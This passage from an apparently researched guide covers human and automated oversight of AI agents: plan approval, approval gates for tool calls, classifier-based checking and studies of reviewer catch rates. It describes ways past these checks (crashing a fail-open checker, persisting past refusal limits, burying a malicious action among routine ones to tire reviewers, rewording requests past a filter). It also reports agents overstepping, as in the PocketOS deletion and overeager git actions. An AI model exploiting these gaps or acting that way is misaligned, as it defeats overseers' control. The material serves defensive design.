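A builder must also choose whether the plan shows goals or exact commands. Goals are quick to read and reveal whether the agent has misunderstood the request, but they can hide a bad method. A developer in Dhanorkar et al.'s study gave the example of a route from X to Y with a break at T. An agent with only a high-level plan might build exactly that route, when the software should let users set the length of the stop. Exact commands leave less room for such surprises, but few people can read fifty of them carefully, and the agent may not yet know some of the values they need. He et al. suggest showing the predicted action beside each step of the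 plan, so that people can see what editing a step would do.

Marking assumptions makes the plan longer, but it shows the reviewer where their knowledge is most useful. One practitioner described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. A line such as "assumes these two systems can connect; not checked" might have prompted someone to check. Waypoint's users felt better able to judge a plan's assumptions than users of ordinary plan mode. But the agent can label only the assumptions it detects. Waypoint has the agent reread its finished draft for hidden ones, but it will still miss some.

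### A database migration in six steps

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move its customer records to a new server. The agent proposes the six steps shown in the first column. The other columns list errors it might make.

| Step in the plan | Error visible in the plan | Error visible only in the command |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up the old database | No step tests whether the backup works | It backs up the test server |
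| 2. Create a customer table on the new server | None | It stores phone numbers as integers, which removes leading zeros |
| 3. Copy the customer records | The shop stays open, so the copy may miss new customers | A leftover date filter skips everyone who joined before 2025 |
| 4. Switch the website to the new server | The switch comes before the check in step 5 | It uses the address of the test server |
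| 5. Check that the copy is complete | None | It counts records with the same date filter, so the totals match |
| 6. Delete the old database | The deletion follows at once, with no waiting period | It names the new server |

The errors in the middle column concern order, timing and missing steps. A reviewer who knows databases could find them in a minute or two without reading any code. Most of these errors would be harder to find if the reviewer saw the agent's steps one at a time.

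The errors in the last column don't change the plan's wording, but three of them together would be enough to lose data permanently. If the agent backs up the wrong server, copies only recent customers, and then uses the same filter to confirm that the copy is complete, every step will appear to have succeeded. Deleting the old database will then erase the records of all customers from before 2025, even if the deletion command is correct.

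So the overseer should approve the plan first, then see step 6 again just before it runs. The preview should give the full name of the database, the number of records in the old and new copies, and the location and size of the backup. Someone who can't read the command could still spot the problem from "Old: 48,210 customers. New: 31,560 customers." The software should count the records itself, because the agent's own check contains the error.

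Showing every command at the start might not tell the overseer which server a command will affect, because the agent might read the server's address from a settings file during step 4. The approved command would then contain only a placeholder for the address. The overseer can approve a limit in advance, such as "only servers in the new production group", and the software can check the real address against that limit once the agent has read it.

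### When a changed plan must go back for approval

Felder and colleagues recommend asking for approval again when a plan's scope, assumptions or evidence change. A builder needs more specific rules than this, because almost every long task involves some change. The plan should go back to the overseer if the new version does any of the following:

- It adds an action that writes, sends, pays or deletes.
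- It uses a tool, account or permission that the approved plan didn't include.
- It affects a different target, or more of the same target, such as another server or a longer list of recipients.
- It removes, weakens or delays a backup or check, or brings forward a step that nobody can undo.
- It relies on something the overseer accepted as true that has turned out to be false.
- It fills in a missing value with one outside the approved limits.

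The agent usually doesn't need to ask before it repeats a step that only reads data, splits a step into smaller parts with the same effect, or stops early and leaves everything in a safe state. It can also retry a step that makes changes if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Creating a folder that may already exist normally meets this condition, but sending a payment doesn't.

Suppose the copy in step 3 fails because the new server is full. The agent can try again without approval, but it has to ask before deleting old log files to make room, even though the goal of the step hasn't changed. The PocketOS deletion was this kind of change, because the agent was trying to get past a problem with its credentials.

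The software around the model should apply these rules, because otherwise the model that changed the plan would also decide whether the change was important. The software can compare each tool call with a list of approved tools, targets and limits. A plan in plain language doesn't specify these in a form that software can check, so the builder has to create the list and show it to the overseer along with the plan.

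When a plan goes back to the overseer, the agent should make no further changes until the overseer decides what to do. The overseer needs to see which steps have already run, how the plan has changed and why. They can then approve the remaining steps, ask for another version, or have the agent undo its work. If an approved plan has waited overnight, the software should also recheck the plan's assumptions, since the database may have changed since the agent inspected it.

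If the agent has to resubmit its plan on most runs, it is probably planning further ahead than its information allows. Asking for approval in two or three stages would then work better than asking for approval of the whole plan at the start.

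## Holding single tool calls until they are approved

Holding individual tool calls for approval lets the overseer check details that a plan leaves open, such as a server's address or an amount. At that point the agent has chosen the tool and every argument, but the call has not run.

### One call, from proposal to decision

Suppose a customer tells an airline's service agent that they booked a flight yesterday and want to cancel it. The airline lets people cancel within 24 hours of booking. After that, they need a business-class ticket, insurance that covers the reason, or a flight that the airline itself has cancelled. In fact the booking is 13 days old, in economy and uninsured. The call goes through the gate like this:

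1. The model proposes `cancel_reservation(reservation_id="R7K2QX")`.
2. The surrounding program intercepts it. It finds cancel_reservation on its list of calls to hold, so it doesn't forward R7K2QX to the booking system.
3. The program saves the tool's name, the argument R7K2QX, the conversation and the point the agent had reached. It files all this as request 481.
4. It shows the reviewer the call and what the argument refers to: "Cancel R7K2QX. One passenger, economy, no insurance, booked 13 days ago. Permanent." These details come from the booking records, since the agent may only be repeating what the customer said.
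5. The reviewer refuses. The program records the decision, the reason, the time and the reviewer's name under request 481.
6. The agent receives a refusal in place of the booking system's reply: "R7K2QX is 13 days old and meets no condition for cancellation. Do not retry. Explain this to the customer." If the reviewer had approved, the program would have checked that the call was unchanged, sent it with R7K2QX and returned the result.

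*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a gate of this kind in a work-order system with 85 tools. On approval, the software resumes from the saved copy instead of asking the model to write the call again, which might produce a different argument.

Some agents write a program containing several tool calls, so the gate has to find those calls before it can hold them. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's agent CUGA, which scans the code the model has written and pauses if it contains a tool on the approval list. In the demonstration, a first filter blocks a request to delete every customer contact. The researchers then simulate a reworded request that gets past the filter, and the gate holds the resulting code before it can delete a database. This shows the gate working once but doesn't measure how often a scan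 would miss a disguised call. In its documentation, Anthropic warns that Claude Code's check for dangerous deletion commands can miss some.

### Choosing which calls to hold

The simplest method is to list the tools that require approval. In Pan and Hou's system, 20 of the 85 tools do. But the same tool can be harmless or dangerous depending on its arguments, so the system also computes a risk level for each call. It starts from the tool's usual level (low, medium, high or critical) and adds a level for each of these conditions the call meets: it affects more than ten records, processes a batch of more than five items, affects a different brand's records, overwrites published content, or can't be undone. It subtracts a level if the call affects a single record, and another if the call stays within the user's own store. Calls that end up high or critical wait for approval.

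Over four weeks, 23 of 1,247 calls that changed something (1.8%) were held or escalated needlessly. That figure doesn't measure how many risky calls went through. If a medium-risk tool irreversibly deletes one record, the reduction for a single record cancels the increase for irreversibility, and the call runs unless the tool is on the approval list. Irreversibility should probably trigger a hold by itself, because losing even one item can matter, as when PocketOS lost a single volume.

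The destination matters most for calls that send data. Claude Code's automatic checker trusts the folder the agent is working in and the code repositories connected to it at the start of the session. It treats any repository the agent connects later as external. Companies can add their own trusted repositories, storage and domains, according to Anthropic.

A gate also needs a rule for calls whose target it can't determine. If the agent tries to delete a folder specified by a variable, and the conversation doesn't show the variable's value, Claude Code's checker blocks the command by default. The agent can try again with the actual path written out. This is a good rule for any gate, because a reviewer can't judge a target that the preview doesn't name.

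Many products hold a call for approval only if it would go outside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the agent can access. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. Calls inside the sandbox run without approval, so this approach is safe only if the sandbox contains nothing valuable.

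### What reviewers can answer

Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026, mainly from public documentation, and found that 15 could hold an action for approval. The products gave reviewers different choices:

| Choices | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | ChatGPT's custom actions | The agent has to redo a nearly correct call |
| Yes, no or edit | LangChain, a toolkit for building agents | The agent may carry on as if its original call had run |
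| Yes, no or comment | The coding agent Devin, for plans | Writing comments takes time |
| Yes, no or always allow | Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Manus | Later calls run without review |

"Always allow" was the most common way to reduce prompts. Each click tends to give the agent more permissions, and Wang and colleagues found only two products with real support for removing or narrowing them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which can do almost anything a shell can. A safer option would allow one command with specific arguments and expire at the end of the task.

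The previews were often poor too. ChatGPT's actions and Manus showed little more than a request for permission, and Claude Code showed the raw command. The most informative displays, such as a line-by-line comparison of old and new text, accompanied file edits and plans. Wang and colleagues point out that prompts for single commands, which make up most approvals, contain the least information for the reviewer.

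### While the agent waits

An agent can keep working while a tool call is under review. In Pan and Hou's system, it is notified that the call is pending, continues with other tasks, and receives the decision once it is made. This suits reviewers who take minutes to respond. But the agent shouldn't do anything that assumes approval, such as telling the airline customer that a refund is on its way.

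An agent needs a fallback for when nobody answers, since waiting indefinitely wastes a night's work if the question comes up at 11 pm. In its more autonomous modes, Claude Code shows a two-minute countdown in the terminal before especially dangerous commands, those that delete a home directory or something equally important. If the countdown runs out, the software refuses the command and gives the agent instructions for what to do instead. Pressing any key stops the countdown, so the user has time to read the command and decide. After three unanswered prompts, the software refuses further commands of this kind without asking, until the user sends a new message.

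Claude Code also has a mode that refuses every call that would need a person's approval. This suits scheduled jobs that nobody is watching.

### When a person judges

A person may know things that are in neither the records nor the conversation. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of development in a code repository). The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Wang and colleagues argue that better models won't remove this kind of ambiguity, because only the user has the missing information.

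Holding each tool call for approval slows the agent and takes up the overseer's attention, since a single request to reorganise some login code can produce dozens of approval prompts. In Anthropic's own controlled test, an automatic checker stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

### When a fixed rule judges

A few lines of code can enforce the airline's cancellation policy without a person. They can look up the booking date, ticket class and insurance, and refuse the call if none of the policy's conditions is met.

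*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested rules like this on 50 simulated airline tasks. The airline's tools would carry out any correctly formatted call, even one the policy forbade. Without such rules, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. The researchers added four rules, which covered cancellations, baggage, passenger numbers, and changes to records the agent hadn't read. Each rule checked the call's arguments and the database, then allowed the call or returned a reason for refusing it.

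With GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that succeeded on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though that test wasn't repeated. The rules didn't call a model, so they added almost no delay or cost.

Blocking bad calls can raise the success rate because a forbidden cancellation makes the task fail. In one task, the customer lied about when they had booked, as in the example above, but the gate's rule does not depend on what the customer says. Agents solved this task in all 16 runs with the gate and in at most one run without it.

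The quality of the rules varied enormously:

| Rule | Calls blocked | Blocked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation conditions | 161 | 100% |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 5% |
| No change to the passenger count | 9 | 100% |

The baggage rule was wrong 40 times out of 42. In a test that removed one rule at a time, the success rate fell only when the cancellation rule was missing. A rule gives the same answer every time, even if it is badly written, so a builder should check a sample of each rule's refusals before relying on it.

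A correct refusal doesn't guarantee that the agent will recover. In one task, the same rule kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts. In a retail test, where the tools already refused forbidden calls, adding rules didn't improve results, and one bug blocked corrected calls that the tools would have accepted. Reddy and colleagues tested the airline rules on the same tasks they used to write them, so new tasks may expose more mistakes.

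### When a model judges

No database field records whether a customer asked to cancel or only asked what cancelling would cost. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a gate that combines code with a model for such questions. Before the agent starts work, a language model turns the written policy into three things for each tool: code that checks the records, yes/no questions about the conversation, and a rule for combining the answers. For cancel_reservation, the questions include these:

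- Does the reservation belong to this user?
- Has the user avoided flying any part of it?
- Does at least one condition for cancellation hold?
- Did the user request the cancellation, and not just ask about it?
- Did the user confirm after seeing the details?

The rule requires a yes to every question. A separate model, Kev-27B, gives the probability of each answer without writing any text. JevAct counts an answer as no only if the probability of yes is 5% or less, so uncertain answers count in the call's favor.

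In a single run with GPT-4.1 as the agent, it solved 50% of the airline tasks without a gate, 57% with only the questions, 68% with only the code and 72% with both. It also solved 50% when it had to reconsider every change once, whether or not the change was wrong. For gpt-oss-120b, reconsidering every change helped as much as the full gate. With the gate, the share of airline tasks solved in all three runs rose for four of six agents and fell for the other two.

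The questions catch fewer bad calls than these success rates might suggest. On 260 labelled calls, Kev-27B flagged 32 of the 101 bad ones and 2 of the 159 good ones. It missed so many bad calls partly because 42 of them violated nothing the questions checked. The questions covered the airline's policy but not everything the user had asked for, so a call could follow the policy and still book the wrong flight.

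Each check took about 2.7 seconds of computing time on one graphics processor, and a whole task cost about $0.0017. Using GPT-4.1 to answer the same questions cost about $0.02 per task, with similar success.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode, now the standard setting for interactive sessions, replaces the human reviewer with a model. Wang and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no deployed product relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe, but this is now out of date.

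The software decides most calls without sending them to the classifier, the model that judges the rest. It first applies the user's own rules for what to allow, refuse or ask about, ignoring any rule broad enough to permit any program. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder, except protected files such as the agent's own settings. The remaining shell commands, web requests and most calls to outside services go to the classifier.

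Anthropic built the classifier in two stages. The first outputs a single yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. A call it clears runs, while a call it flags goes to the second stage, which reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
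| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees, the second from only 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond its instructions, and the third from 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The second stage can only release calls that the first has flagged, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. In a session with 200 calls like the employees', the first stage alone would wrongly block about 17 on average, compared with 0.8 for both stages together. These figures describe an earlier version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has since added many rules. After one round of improvements, the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

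The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of most tools, because an explanation might persuade it that a dangerous action is fine and a web page might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. When Anthropic hid the user's messages as well as the explanations and tool output, the classifier missed fewer dangerous calls but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. But without most tool output, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found "job abc123" in a search or made it up.

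In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the history of a shared repository. Anthropic's current instructions require the user to name the specific danger, such as overwriting a particular branch.

The classifier also enforces limits stated in conversation, such as "don't push". But it rereads the conversation to find them, and compaction can delete them, as happened with Yue's instruction. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything the agent must never do.

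When the classifier refuses a call, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer method. If the classifier refuses three calls in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Each check adds a round trip to a server before the command runs. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging most individual and team subscribers for the extra model use.

The published error rates for automatic judges come from different tests, so only large differences mean anything:

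| Judge | Harmless calls stopped | Harmful or incorrect calls missed |
|---|---|---|
| JevAct's code, after one round of corrections | 1.4% | Anything the code doesn't cover |
| JevAct's questions, answered by Kev-27B | 1.3% | 68% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 0.4% | 17% of overeager actions |

JevAct's code stopped 11.3% of correct calls before a round of corrections in which a language model reviewed examples of the code's refusals. Code is the best choice for enforcing a policy that depends only on the records. A language model is useful when the decision depends on what the user said, and a person is useful when it depends on what the user meant but didn't say.

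### When the check itself fails

A checker can crash, time out or return something unreadable. Reddy and colleagues' system lets the call through if a rule's own code fails. JevAct also lets the call through when its code fails, and after two refusals it runs the agent's next proposal without a check. Auto mode instead refuses any call for which it gets no verdict.

Letting calls through keeps a faulty gate from blocking legitimate work, which is a reasonable concern when a rule can be wrong 40 times out of 42. But the gate then offers no protection when it breaks, and perhaps nobody notices. An attacker who can crash the checker can get any call past it. JevAct's limit also rewards an agent for persisting.

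Blocking is safer for each call, but it means an outage at the company that runs the model can halt everyone's work, and people may respond by switching the checks off. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with permission checks disabled.

The builder can set different policies for different calls. If a check fails on a call that only reads data or is easy to undo, the program can run it and record the failure. If the call is hard to undo, the program should hold it. If an agent keeps proposing a refused call, the program should alert a person, as auto mode does, rather than let the call through.

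### Ten common calls

The following table suggests a starting point for a company whose agent writes software and handles customer bookings. "Notify" means the call runs at once and the overseer gets a message. "Forbid" means nobody can approve the call through the gate, so anyone who wants it done has to do it themselves.

| Call | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project | Run | It changes nothing |
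| Edit a project file under version control | Run | The user can restore the old version |
| Install a package the project already lists | Notify | Somebody chose the package, but it may run new code |
| Push code to the agent's own branch | Notify | Others can see it, but it isn't in the product yet |
| Email someone outside the company | Hold | Nobody can reliably recall it |
| Cancel a customer's booking | Hold | A rule can refuse ineligible bookings first; a person checks the rest |
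| Pay a new supplier | Hold | A wrong account number may lose the money |
| Delete a production database | Hold | The preview must give its name, contents and latest backup |
| Send a password or access token to an unknown address | Forbid | The recipient can use it immediately |
| Change the agent's own approval rules | Forbid | It could remove every other entry in this table |

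## What reviewers catch when they see an action in advance

A gate lets an overseer stop a harmful action, but the overseer still has to recognise it. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions the overseer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions they stop. A builder needs both figures to judge how well an overseer does, because someone who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but also blocks every harmless action. Most studies of human reviewers report only one of the two.

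### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

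The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If a tester had checked those commands too, the share of commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

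Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

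Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer who sees the name of their own database in a deletion command has more reason to stop and read it. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care.

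Anthropic doesn't report a false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment, which is its biggest gap. If the testers also rejected 13.6% of the harmless commands, their rejections had nothing to do with danger. In everyday use, people reject only 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so the testers probably did better than chance, but that figure comes from different people doing different work. The 13.6% catch rate doesn't necessarily apply to human reviewers in general, but the experiment does show that a builder can't count on reviewers to notice a dangerous command on their own.

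Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

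### Why people reject more plans than prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may well be true, but the two percentages aren't enough to show it.

A plan contains more to object to than a single step does. Suppose a user would object to 3% of individual steps, whether they see them in a plan or in separate prompts. If the objections are independent, the user would object to at least one step in 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even if they review plans no more carefully than separate prompts.

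People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to harm. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers use planning to agree with the agent on what a task requires. A developer who replies "use the existing login page" has rejected a plan that may have been harmless. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, since the agent hasn't started the task.

A 97% approval rate also doesn't prove that people are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of prompts. To compare plans with prompts properly, a researcher would have to mix sound and flawed examples of each and measure how often people approve the sound ones and the flawed ones. A study of everyday tasks by He and colleagues did this for plans alone and found that people trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones.

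### Reviewers who caught more

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Of these, 11 were necessary for the user's request and 7 went beyond it, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Every prompt described the action in plain words, including the data, recipient or amount.

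The 34 people who had to decide on every action stopped the seven excessive ones 59.6% of the time, on average. They also stopped 5.9% of the necessary actions, and took about eight seconds per action. They stopped a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time and the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet 65% of the time, but a phone call to the airport only 12% of the time. The call went beyond the request, but many users would probably have been glad of it, so the 59.6% average understates how well people caught actions that could do damage.

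Several things could explain why these people caught so much more than Anthropic's testers. They read plain descriptions instead of commands, they knew exactly what the user had asked for, and they saw only 18 prompts. More than a third of those prompts deserved a refusal, which gave people a reason to keep reading. We can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered. It was also a simulation, with no real money or data at stake.

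For a second group of 44, a model approved eight of the necessary actions and passed the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the person. This group stopped 53.9% of the excessive actions, no better than the people who saw all eighteen, probably because eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone. Removing eight prompts saved only a little time.

A third group of 35 wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They stopped only 39.6% of the excessive actions. (Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, but the gap remained without them.) The group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. In 56 cases, participants had said beforehand that the assistant should never take the action but had set the rule to "ask". They approved the action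 in 24 of these cases.

All three groups felt highly in control, so a builder who asks users whether they feel in control will learn little about how many harmful actions those users stop.

### Watching the agent and missing the page

An overseer who watches an agent work has more context available than a single prompt contains, but may not look at it. Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 web pages for *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each with one manipulative feature, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Twenty-two people did half the tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, doing the other half. The study counted letting a recording play as approval and skipping it as an objection.

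Compared with working alone, the supervisors avoided the manipulation more often on ten pages, equally often on four and less often on two. Tang and colleagues describe this as an improvement on 14 pages, but that count includes the four pages with equal results, where everyone avoided the manipulation either way.

In an earlier test without supervision, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five were also where the supervisors did worst:

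| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Consent box ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded consent box | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

An agent that can tell when to ask may still get a bad answer. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, but the weak results were mostly on pages where the problem was hidden or looked like normal practice. Several participants accepted compulsory registration because so many real websites require it.

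The supervisors' better results came largely from caution. They often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, without noticing the manipulation. The same habit would end plenty of harmless tasks, but the study can't show how many because every page contained a manipulation. People also tended to look only at what the agent had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones."

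A plan can reduce how often an overseer has to make such judgements. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites, and compared four strategies that differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they followed it. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies didn't help people as much to step in once such an action appeared. Stepping in depended on whether people recognised that a risky moment called for their judgement, and on which controls they had. This supports Osprey's combination of an approved plan and a gate for risky steps.

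### Checks that could not have found the mistake

In the remaining studies, reviewers examined finished work. They had more time and evidence than someone deciding whether to approve an action, so we would expect them to have found more problems.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in the other two it had a silent defect, which the tests didn't detect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

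| Stage | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the supplied tests | 65 of 71 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came from people who found the defect without a targeted check. Nearly everyone checked something, but often in a way that couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the code added up a customer's charges and ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its code might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

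Participants who missed a defect seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign of success than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make mistakes easier to find. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using a web agent called Magentic-UI. In the first, people supervised the agent while it worked on several tasks. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't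 find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

In the second study, people judged completed answers using three kinds of summary:

| Summary | Wrong answers identified | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text linked to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
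| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The tasks varied between summaries, which may explain some of the differences in results. But the participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, though a reasonable process can still include a misread price.

The third study compared Magentic-UI's ordinary record of its actions with a version that added the list of requirements and assumptions, linked to the evidence. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which is too small a change to mean much with 48 judgements per version. The reported averages imply that people identified 13 of 24 wrong answers with either version, and that the whole gain came from wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers. People found errors faster with the new version, taking 230 seconds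 instead of 271, but they were also more confident when they missed one, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

### How more requests can lower safety

If reviewers get worse as prompts accumulate, showing them more actions can let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this. The chance that a reviewer recognises a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

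where n is the number of requests they have reviewed so far and C is their capacity, the number they can review before they begin to tire. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is perfect up to the 25th request. Their reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request, to 70% at the 40th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day and five of them, scattered at random, are dangerous. A reviewer who sees all 100 will catch an average of 56% of the dangerous ones, or about 2.8 of the five. Now suppose an automatic filter shows the reviewer only 30 actions, including four of the dangerous ones. The reviewer has barely tired by the end and will stop nearly all four. More dangerous actions are stopped overall, even though the fifth runs without review.

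Showing the reviewer fewer actions is safer only if the filter selects enough of the dangerous ones. In this example, it has to select at least three of the five. If it selects only two, the reviewer can stop at most two, which is worse than if they had seen every action.

Turan ran the model on 125 coding actions, using a language model's risk scores as the filter:

| Capacity | Safest share of actions to show | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the reviewer sees everything |
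|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary work. The general result also follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, as Turan acknowledges. The simulation had no human participants, and how quickly reviewers tire in it is a guess.

The model also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind a stream of routine ones. With a capacity of 25 and a gate that shows the reviewer 88% of routine actions, 50 routine actions are enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the gate shows only 26% of them, the attack fails until the attacker sends about 100.

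Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, which supports the decline Turan describes. But they missed about 83% even early in a session, whereas Turan's fresh reviewer catches everything. If real reviewers are like those testers, sending fewer prompts could at best keep the catch rate near 17% rather than 5%. Raising it much further would take a better preview, a reviewer who knows the work, or an automatic checker.

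### What to show and how often to ask

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a ride to the airport, and the assistant tries to read the user's bank records. A bare prompt might show `get_transactions(days=90)`. A better one would read:

> **Read your bank transactions from the last 90 days**
> You asked for: a ride to the airport
> The assistant's reason: to check your travel budget
> Your request doesn't mention bank data

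The studies suggest several rules for such a preview, though none of them tested the rules together:

- **Start with the effect and the target.** Yan's participants could judge plain descriptions in seconds. The exact command can sit behind a link for anyone who can read it.
- **Put the user's request beside the action.** Many harmful actions look normal until the reviewer remembers what they asked for.
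- **Show what the agent assumed or couldn't find**, such as "Youth price not found; estimated".
- **Include a fact that would look different if the action were wrong.** For the billing code, this could be "Charge $20, refund $20, balance $20". A line saying "all tests passed" wouldn't help, because the silent defects passed the tests too.
- **Show what the agent passed over** when it has made a choice for the user, such as the cheaper items in a shop.
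- **Leave out ticks and reassurance that come from the agent.** Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks in their own design made people too confident.

No study has established how many prompts a person can review well. The fall in Anthropic's experiment had happened by the time testers had seen 50 prompts, so a builder might start with a limit of about 20 per session and check whether reviewers make worse decisions on the later ones. To stay within the limit, the builder can ask people only about serious harm and questions that only the user can answer, and leave the rest to fixed rules or a classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

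If an agent reaches the limit, the software should pause it and alert someone. Letting the excess actions run would give an attacker an easy way past the gate.

A limit also has to allow for changes in how people oversee agents. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* watched agents more closely when a task was risky and less closely under time pressure or as their confidence in the agent grew. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users approve less and interrupt more. They appear to have replaced approving actions in advance with watching and stepping in. Frequent interruptions show that these users are paying some attention, but they may be interrupting to correct the agent's approach rather than to prevent harm. An irreversible action should still require approval, however experienced the user is.

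### Testing reviewers with planted actions

A builder can measure a catch rate by planting harmful requests among the real ones:

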